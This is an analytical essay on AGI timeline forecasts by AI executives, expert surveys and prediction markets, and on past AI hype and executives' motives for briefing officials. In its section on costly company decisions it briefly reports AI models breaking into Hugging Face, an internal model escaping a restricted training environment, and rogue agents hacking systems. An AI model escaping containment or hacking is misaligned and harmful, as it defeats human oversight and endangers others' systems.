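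Testing officials would be more useful still, since they are the people executives brief. They do answer surveys about advanced AI. In one, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). But that survey measured what they believed, and there seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies the date or definition of AGI for officials or legislators. One obstacle is sample size. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part in two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 8.5 points, so researchers would probably have to include congressional staff.

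## How executives' dates compare with other forecasts and with past predictions

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Two months later Altman told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. Most forecasters outside the companies give later dates, although some moved their dates much closer to the executives' during 2026. The dates are hard to compare because few of them refer to the same kind of system.

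### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of each job's economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey compares AI with the professionals of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools, whereas OpenAI's Charter sets no base year.

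Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent. For an expert with exactly these views, the chance that AGI has arrived would not pass 50 percent until the late 2050s. A 20 percent chance by 2039 is still large for something that could upend most office work.

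The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

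An estimate by METR changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. Kokotajlo's model had given so large an effect by November a chance of under 4 percent. But METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would make the AI contribution about 1.2 or 2.4 by the same conversion.

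AI Futures doesn't sell an AI model, but its evidence comes largely from inside Anthropic, including employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. It also wants companies to pause, and an early date makes that more urgent. But its members have moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed theirs back during 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes are consistent with responding to evidence, but a ministry that planned around any one of these updates would soon have had to redo its plans.

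Anthropic's staff mostly share their executives' optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of them expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of American workers thought so about their own jobs. Making a single discovery requires far less than powerful AI, which has to outdo Nobel laureates in most fields. The staff's views are also weak independent evidence for Amodei's dates, because the staff work for him and see many of the same internal results.

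Prediction markets fall in between. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the markets' central estimates were in the 2030s. They also report that the expected wait for AGI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, had fallen from 50 years to five, counting from 2025, even for versions of AGI that include robotics. Metaculus forecasters stake their reputations rather than money. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

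| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | May 2025 | Human level "in many fields" | Before January 2029 |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | AGI, under each market's own rules | 2030s |
| Forecasting Research's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
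| Forecasting Research's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent before 2028 |

### A 69-year gap inside one survey

Changing only the definition can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. The 1,714 responses, combined, gave an even chance by 2047. The same survey asked when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of that by 2116.

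An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date when machines can do every task should be close to the date when they can do every occupation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the definition, which counts an occupation as automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone has bought them. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation of the 69-year gap, which is that full automation also requires deployment in the economy. A likelier explanation is that people think of things computers already do when asked about "every task", but of surgeons and plumbers when asked about "every occupation".

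The form of the question also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and the other half how likely it would be in 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

AI Impacts arrived at "an even chance by 2047" by fitting a probability curve to each response, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent. That average can differ from what a typical researcher thought. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 30 and 25 percent, the average is 50 percent, although two of the three think it unlikely. A later AI Impacts analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the questions about tasks and occupations and reports the median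 expert's forecast instead. That expert thought full automation 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103, and a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1 percent or less. Advisers could therefore quote the same survey to an official as "even odds by 2047" or "one in five by 2048".

The HLMI date had been 2060 a year before. An estimate that moves 13 years in one year is an equally weak basis for planning and for telling an executive that he is wrong.

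### The 76 percent who doubted scaling

In March 2025 Salvaggio used a different survey to argue that AGI was not imminent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked 475 researchers about "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI, and 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. The question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so someone who expected a new idea to lead to AGI by 2030 could have been among the 76 percent.

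Since then companies have kept scaling, not only by training larger models on more text but also by rewarding models for completing tasks, giving them longer to reason and connecting them to tools. Companies were already using all of these methods when the survey came out and have mostly done more of the same since, though a researcher who voted "unlikely" might call the last three new approaches and feel vindicated. The 76 percent may still be right, since no system has met the strictest definitions of AGI, but after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 a repeat of the survey would probably find fewer researchers who hold that view.

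### Executives' dates that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including one each by Musk, Altman and Amodei. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so its 20 percent success rate doesn't measure how reliable executives are in general. Several verdicts also depend on how one reads the claim.

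| Claim | Due | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Met: some firms were using agents | Missed: little change in most firms' output |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Partly met: probably most of Anthropic's code | Missed |
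| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Cannot fail, since it only "could" emerge | Open until mid-2027 |
| Altman, May 2025: AGI in Trump's term | January 2029 | Arguably met: human level "in many fields" | Open under the Charter definition |

Musk's prediction is the clearest failure, and no reasonable reading makes it true. Three months after his deadline, the best models still scored below 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which members of the public could finish.

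Amodei's prediction about code was wrong on the date but roughly right about the direction. He expected AI to write 90 percent of code between June and September 2025, and thought it might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the first part unmet. It also considered the share of code a poor measure, because Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20 to 40 percent faster even though it was probably writing most of the code they committed. In June 2026, Amodei claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is less than 90 percent of all code, but it would have seemed far-fetched a few years earlier.

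Anthropic's own date matters more because the company gave it to several governments. Redwood Research made the prediction testable by interpreting powerful AI as AI that can do virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific research at a given company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI is obviously incapable of all of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends.

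Progress has since outpaced at least one of those trends. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in hours of skilled human work. Redwood extrapolated that models would complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. According to Forecasting Research, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes in early May. Redwood also expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering by early 2027. By November METR thought the pace of all of Anthropic's AI progress had doubled, which is harder to achieve than doubling the engineers' speed.

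Anthropic may still be wrong. To show what its date would require, Redwood sketched a timeline in which AI does virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and powerful AI follows the following March. Lifland and colleagues, who are not sceptics, expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027. Their closest equivalent to powerful AI is a system that beats top experts at virtually everything, which they give about even odds of existing nine months after Anthropic's window closes. Anthropic's date would be early by months, or perhaps a year or two, if they are right, and by decades if Forecasting Research's panel is right.

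Amodei's date for powerful AI is now slightly later than the one Anthropic gave in March 2025. Anthropic's date was then 20 to 24 months away, which meant late 2026 to early 2027. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Neither statement included a probability, so a reader can't tell how much his opinion changed.

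Some recent statements may be sincere and even correct, but they don't specify any observation that would count against them. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports that in September Amodei expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. In October, Anthropic's Jack Clark addressed economists and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, thinks it is clear that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a term for runaway technological change.

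### Forecasts that were too cautious

Many of the executives' critics and most neutral forecasters have also been wrong, usually by expecting too little. The worst miss was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. When more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

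Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

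Todd has also checked his own forecasts, and they did poorly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that scores rise in a straight line. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a model that has just doubled a very low score may soon double a much higher one.

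Revenue also surprised forecasters. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast was too high this time, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

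In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had described in *AI 2027*. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months.

Todd's scorecard covers a short and unusually fast period, and it mostly concerns test scores and revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, Todd among them, have been right. The executives therefore have the better recent record on capabilities, but that isn't much reason to trust their forecasts about the economy. Their record does make the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 harder to defend. Similar forecasters expected slower progress than occurred on the short-range questions that have already been settled, so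 the panel's dates are probably too late as well, unless the last few occupations prove extremely hard to automate.

### What earlier governments bought

On 7 July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". At the demonstration, reporters saw an IBM computer learn, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy planned to build a machine that could read and write, and to finish it in about a year for about $100,000.

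Rosenblatt's team built a perceptron that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple perceptrons could not learn, and funders largely lost interest in neural networks. The Navy had also predicted machines that would recognise people and translate speech instantly. Neural networks descended from the perceptron now do both, half a century later than the Navy predicted.

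The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists other famous predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. The archive includes only failed predictions and those still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

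Both men worked at universities that received generous public funding. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's AI group, and it then spent about $3 million a year on AI there. ARPA made the first grant before Minsky made his predictions with dates, so they can't have been the reason for it. The agency liked to back talented people and leave them alone. That ended after Congress required, in 1969, that military research have a direct military purpose. In 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year with Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university, because it felt the researchers had promised a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. The system they built understood English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James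 Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end most university funding for AI.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest parallel to today's talk of a race. In 1982 the country's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason, hold conversations and translate. It spent roughly $400 million, mostly on machines designed to run many steps of logical deduction at once. American researchers warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over the following decade. It promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Britain also announced a £350 million programme.

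The Japanese project built working computers, but few people wanted them because cheap general-purpose machines had improved so quickly. The ministry wound the project down in 1992 and offered its software free. DARPA had already cut AI spending sharply in the late 1980s, because the new head of its computing office thought much of the work was clever programming that was unlikely to lead to intelligence. The American research did lead to a scheduling program, though this was not the purpose for which Congress had been asked for $1 billion. The program helped the military move supplies for the Gulf War in 1991, and DARPA estimated that it had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI.

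In all these cases the funders' only recourse was to stop paying. None of them had agreed in advance what result, by what date, would end the programme, so each decision depended on the patience of whoever was in charge. An important difference today is that the companies have products people pay for. Simon's wrong prediction about 1985 is a poor reason for a government to ignore them. But the Fifth Generation shows that a claim about a foreign rival can secure public money even when the rival's own approach is going to fail.

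### Why company spending proves less than it seems to

Executives' defenders often argue that a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres must believe what it tells governments. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this argument when they describe capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game" and count it among the inputs that carry real predictive information.

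Spending suggests that executives expect AI to be valuable, but it is weak evidence for a date, partly because the spending and the forecast usually come from the same few people. If Altman expects AGI by 2029 and orders data centres for that reason, the orders show that he believes his forecast but add no new evidence that it is right. An official who treats the forecast and the construction as separate evidence is therefore counting Altman's opinion twice.

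The bet can also make sense for someone who thinks AGI unlikely. A hypothetical company spends $100 billion on computers. It earns $1 trillion if AGI arrives by 2030, and $80 billion from ordinary customers if it doesn't. The company breaks even on average if the chance of AGI by then is about 2 percent. A chief executive who put the chance at 3 percent would build the same data centres as one who was certain, and fear of losing customers to a rival might persuade even one who put it at zero to build them.

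Many outside investors rely on the executives for their view of the technology, so their investments are a weak check on the executives' dates. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague, distant promises of AGI attract venture capital because nobody can test them yet, and that the size of the investment then makes the promises look more credible. The paper is a theoretical analysis of statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't measure how much investment depended on those statements. It also treats AGI as further from feasible than it looks today. Even so, the circularity is real, and customers' spending on coding tools doesn't remove it, because that spending shows only that the tools are useful now.

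A payment that depended on AGI arriving by a specific date would be much better evidence. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came close to that until April 2026, when the companies, which knew as much about the technology as anyone, dropped the AGI condition.

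## Why executives bring AGI dates to officials: the competing explanations

Executives lose little if the AGI dates they give officials turn out to be wrong, so people have asked what executives gain by offering them. Critics usually say they gain money, lighter rules or protection from competitors. Others think the executives believe their dates and feel a duty to warn. The explanations lead to different predictions about which dates executives give, to whom and when, and the public record fits some explanations better than others.

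### What a near date can do for a company

The simplest explanation is that near dates get officials' attention. Officials can't deal with every problem at once, and one due after the next election can usually wait. An executive who says "2027" is more likely to get a meeting than one who says "2045". If this were the main reason for the dates, they would tend to fall within the current government's term. In 2025 they did, since Anthropic and Altman both told officials that AGI or something like it would come while President Trump was in office. But Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Amodei had said in October 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Trump had not yet won the election, so Anthropic already had the date when it fitted the wording to its audience.

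A race with China gives officials a reason to help AI companies as well as listen to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that some other country is racing or soon will. Anyone who accepts all four has reason to free domestic developers from rules and to slow foreign ones down, which is roughly what OpenAI asked for in March 2025. A date supports only the first assumption, so we would expect executives who want this kind of help to talk about China as well as dates, as they did in 2025.

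Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They object that a race endangers everyone, including the winner. If each country that races lowers both countries' scores by 1.5 points because of the added risk, a country racing alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back. But if the other country is racing, joining in gives −1 and holding back gives −1.5. With these numbers, the best policy depends on whether the rival is racing. That makes a claim about China's plans at least as important as a date for AGI. Altman reportedly could not support such a claim when intelligence officials pressed him in 2017.

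Large companies may also want rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If a licence cost every developer $20 million a year in testing and legal fees, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Such a licence looks urgent to officials who are told that AGI will arrive soon.

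Altman's 2023 request for licences fits this explanation, except that he wanted them only above a capability threshold, which would have spared most small developers. OpenAI's later campaign against state laws fits badly, because those laws might have burdened small rivals too. Chip controls are a better example, since they hold back Chinese competitors mostly at Nvidia's expense.

*AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that executives want to distract lawmakers from the AI that companies already sell. It considers four futures, in which AGI either arrives or doesn't, and lawmakers write rules for either AGI or existing AI. If AGI arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear under either set of rules. If it doesn't, rules for existing AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary products. A company should therefore prefer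 that lawmakers think about AGI.

The weak point of the distraction explanation is its assumption that AGI rules are harmless to the industry if AGI never comes. Sanders and Casar's bill would threaten engineers with prison even if superintelligence proved impossible, and an enforced pause would cost companies money whether or not AGI arrived. Executives trying to distract officials should also avoid subjects such as copyright. OpenAI instead raised the subject with the White House, saying that America would lose the AI race without the freedom to train on copyrighted work.

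Executives may also give officials AGI dates for the publicity. A Senate hearing provides it free in a serious setting, and investors can watch. If so, public dates should be bolder than private ones and cluster around fundraising. Altman testified in May 2025, a month after OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank. But OpenAI has needed money almost continuously, so nearly any hearing would have fallen close to a funding round. Altman had also reportedly given Trump the same forecast in a private phone call in January.

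Or the executives may believe what they say. If so, they should give similar dates to people who can do nothing for them, and some should have held the view before it benefited them. In 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. That is very close to the date Altman gave the Senate fourteen years later. Young companies want investors, so Legg had an interest too, but he was years away from asking a government for power stations. University researchers such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who have no model to sell, have also warned about AGI.

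### Reasons to play AGI down

An executive who convinces a legislator that AGI is near may win a subsidy, but may also prompt regulation. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may oppose the next data centre. Sarma and colleagues expect this sort of worry to affect what companies disclose. They think individual laboratories may hesitate to measure how much of their research AI already does, or to share the results, because of competition, regulation and the risk to their reputations. Such measurements would be one of the best early signs of rapid progress.

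Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Altman as saying that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", and contrasts this with Altman's assurances to investors that large returns would follow.

If self-interest explains both the bold claims and the modest ones, it can explain anything an executive might say. The theory is testable only if it predicts which audience will hear which version. The simplest version is that executives promise AGI to funders and reassure people who write rules. Altman has followed this pattern only some of the time. He reassured senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool, but at the same hearing he asked them to require licences for powerful AI models. On 1 September 2026, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". That is surprising if he talks about AGI mainly to impress investors, although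 he added that AGI was more or less here.

### What a costless message is worth

An official can learn from cheap talk, which is a statement the sender gives up nothing to make. How much she learns depends on how often the sender would say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near. Out of 100 situations that look the same to her, AGI is near in 20 and far off in 80. A company says "soon" in all 20 cases where AGI is near. If it also says "soon" in 90 percent of the cases where AGI is far off, she hears "soon" 20 + 72 = 92 times, and it is true 20 times. Her estimate therefore rises only from 20 percent to about 22 percent when she hears it. If the company says "soon" in just 10 percent of the cases where AGI is far off, she hears it 20 + 8 = 28 times, and her estimate rises to about 71 percent.

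In general, if her first estimate is p and the company's false-alarm rate is f, her new estimate is p / (p + (1 − p)f). The formula doesn't include motive. A cynic who says "soon" to raise money and an honest enthusiast who would expect AGI soon in almost any circumstances could both have a false-alarm rate of 90 percent, and in that case the official should give their statements the same weight. Proving that an executive is sincere would therefore tell her little about when AGI will arrive.

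So proving that an executive is self-interested would not show that the date is wrong either. One reader replied to *AGI Hype* that the incentive to exaggerate did not change the reader's own expectation that AGI was imminent. The essay's writer largely agreed, but thought officials should base their estimate on research across the whole field and divide their effort among short-, medium- and long-term risks.

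Agreement among companies is weaker evidence when they don't judge independently. If two companies each had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and judged independently, hearing "soon" from both would raise the official's estimate to about 96 percent. If the second company only repeated the first, her estimate would stay at 71 percent. AI companies hire one another's staff, read much of the same research and compete for the same investors, so they are somewhere between these two cases, probably closer to the second.

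In this example, a denial would prove that AGI is not near, because the company never says "not soon" when AGI is near. Real executives have reasons to play AGI down, so their denials are less reliable too.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry more information when the sender and the listener want similar things. Neither a company nor a government wants an AI system to escape and attack a hospital, so officials have some reason to trust a company's warning about that, and less reason to trust its claims about how large a subsidy the country needs.

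### Which acts are costly enough to be informative

Officials can also look at what companies do. An expensive decision is good evidence that a company believes what it says about AGI only if a company that privately doubted AGI would have been much less likely to make the same decision. Few of the companies' expensive decisions meet this condition.

| Act | Main cost to the company | Why a company that doubted AGI might do it anyway |
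|---|---|---|
| Building or leasing data centres | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Customers already pay for today's models |
| Delaying a release | Sales, and time for rivals to catch up | A dangerous product could bring lawsuits or a ban |
| Pausing training | Idle computers and slower research | A model has just escaped from a test |
| Following safety laws | Staff time and disclosure | The law requires it |
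| Warning investors of catastrophe | Possibly a lower share price | Investors can sue over risks it left out |

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing certain payments could put the company in default on others. These commitments are a gamble, but like other spending on data centres, they could pay off without AGI.

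OpenAI made a different sacrifice in August 2026, giving up time and computing power. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after its models broke into Hugging Face and its tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, for two weeks on the models it was about to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes these measures. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also began monitoring its models much more closely, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

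A second pause followed in September, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on the 20th, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI resumed training and evaluating its most capable models on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The pause lasted only eleven days, but it was not free. If 100,000 chips had stood idle the whole time at a hypothetical cost of $2 an hour each, OpenAI would have wasted about $53 million. Losing eleven days to Anthropic and Google probably mattered more. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the immediate dangers of its models seriously, but poor evidence of when it expected AGI, because a company that expected AGI in 2060 would also have had to stop a model from breaking out.

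Anthropic's conduct that summer was less consistent. In June it called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 2 September it had paused some training following hacks by rogue AI agents. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) compared this pause with OpenAI's response.

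A company can believe that all developers should pause and still see no point in pausing alone. But a company risks almost nothing by calling for a global pause when nobody expects one, so officials can't learn much from the call about what the company believes.

Accepting binding rules could be more informative, depending on the rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. California's law is mandatory, but companies may refuse to sign the European code, as Meta did in 2025, so following the code is slightly better evidence. A company would provide stronger evidence by giving regulators its internal records of how much AI was speeding up its own research. It would be giving up a commercial secret and inviting regulation, and officials could use the records to judge the forecast themselves.

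### What the critics argue

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that AGI is so abstract and so absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. In its view, people who promised that technology would solve social problems once had to explain how, but now they need only say that AGI will change everything. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI by arguing that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offered the best chance of solving it.

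AI Now thinks governments use the supposed race to AGI as an excuse for doing little about the AI that people already live with. It also thinks those who warn of extinction help the industry, because describing AI as all-powerful makes it more attractive to customers and feeds the idea of an arms race.

The argument about priorities remains strong whether or not AGI is near. A tired official might accept "AGI will fix it" as an answer to a question about power stations. Other parts of the case now look weaker. AI Now wrote that there was little beyond speculation to show how far the next leap would go, and cited scholars who think large models can only remix what people have made. Since then, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The claim that warnings of extinction serve as advertising is also too simple, because advertisers don't usually try to get their product banned. The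 warnings may have promoted the product, but they also led members of Congress to propose banning it.

Hanna and Bender make the more political argument that claims of AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because people who expect a machine to bring abundance can treat public services and ordinary science as a waste of time. Altman, for example, has imagined giving everyone a share of an AGI's computing power, a variation on universal basic income. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears a promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

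That is a useful question to put to an executive, but some of their examples don't concern AGI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested using AI on traffic and homelessness, and he could have said the same about ordinary software. They also treat people who believe in a benevolent superintelligence and people who fear a lethal one as two branches of the same myth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, their example of the fearful branch, may be wrong, but he wants to stop the companies and isn't trying to win them business.

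Belsunces Gonçalves calls promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype, which collapses when the product disappoints, deep hype can continue for decades because its promoters can always revise the date or the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves counts predicted dangers among these promises and calls them "wishful worries", imagined threats that crowd out current problems and let technology leaders pose as guardians. Belsunces Gonçalves also points out that Altman has a stake in Worldcoin, an identity and payments project marketed as infrastructure for the age of AI, so he could profit both from the disruption and from a remedy for it.

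The dates that executives gave officials do not fit this theory well, because "late 2026 or early 2027" and the end of a presidential term are not undefined futures. An executive who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would have been safer saying "within a generation". The theory fits the definitions better, since they were loose enough to let most of the same executives claim success or ask for more time. The paper is also inconsistent about the timing of an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which it places six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023 but dates to 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the testimony.

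All three critiques concern the effects of AGI talk more than what executives privately think. Executives could be sincere and still draw money and attention away from problems that AI Now considers more urgent, so defending their honesty doesn't answer that criticism.

### The Musk trial and the MisAnthropic Statement

Private documents should be the best evidence of motive, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced many of them. During the three-week trial in 2026, Musk, Altman and Brockman testified about their text messages, emails and Brockman's private journal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict doesn't help establish motive, because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The judge accepted this and dismissed his claims.

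The emails help a little more. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email was private and not written for officials, but it may still have been a sales pitch, because Altman wanted the support of Musk, who was rich and feared both AI and Google.

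An email from September 2017 is better evidence because sending it risked alienating Musk, who was OpenAI's main source of money at the time. Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, told Musk that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, and for that reason did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. People who regarded AGI as a slogan would have had little reason to quarrel with their chief funder over who would control it. The email shows that some of OpenAI's founders took AGI seriously in private, but it gives no date for AGI and can't show what Altman believed when he briefed a senator eight years later.

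O'Brien (2026) observes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that the trial showed Musk and Altman agreed on one thing, that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Both main theories of motive predict this. People would seek billions if they believed in AGI and thought it needed vast computing power, or if they wanted the money and saw AGI as a good reason to ask for it.

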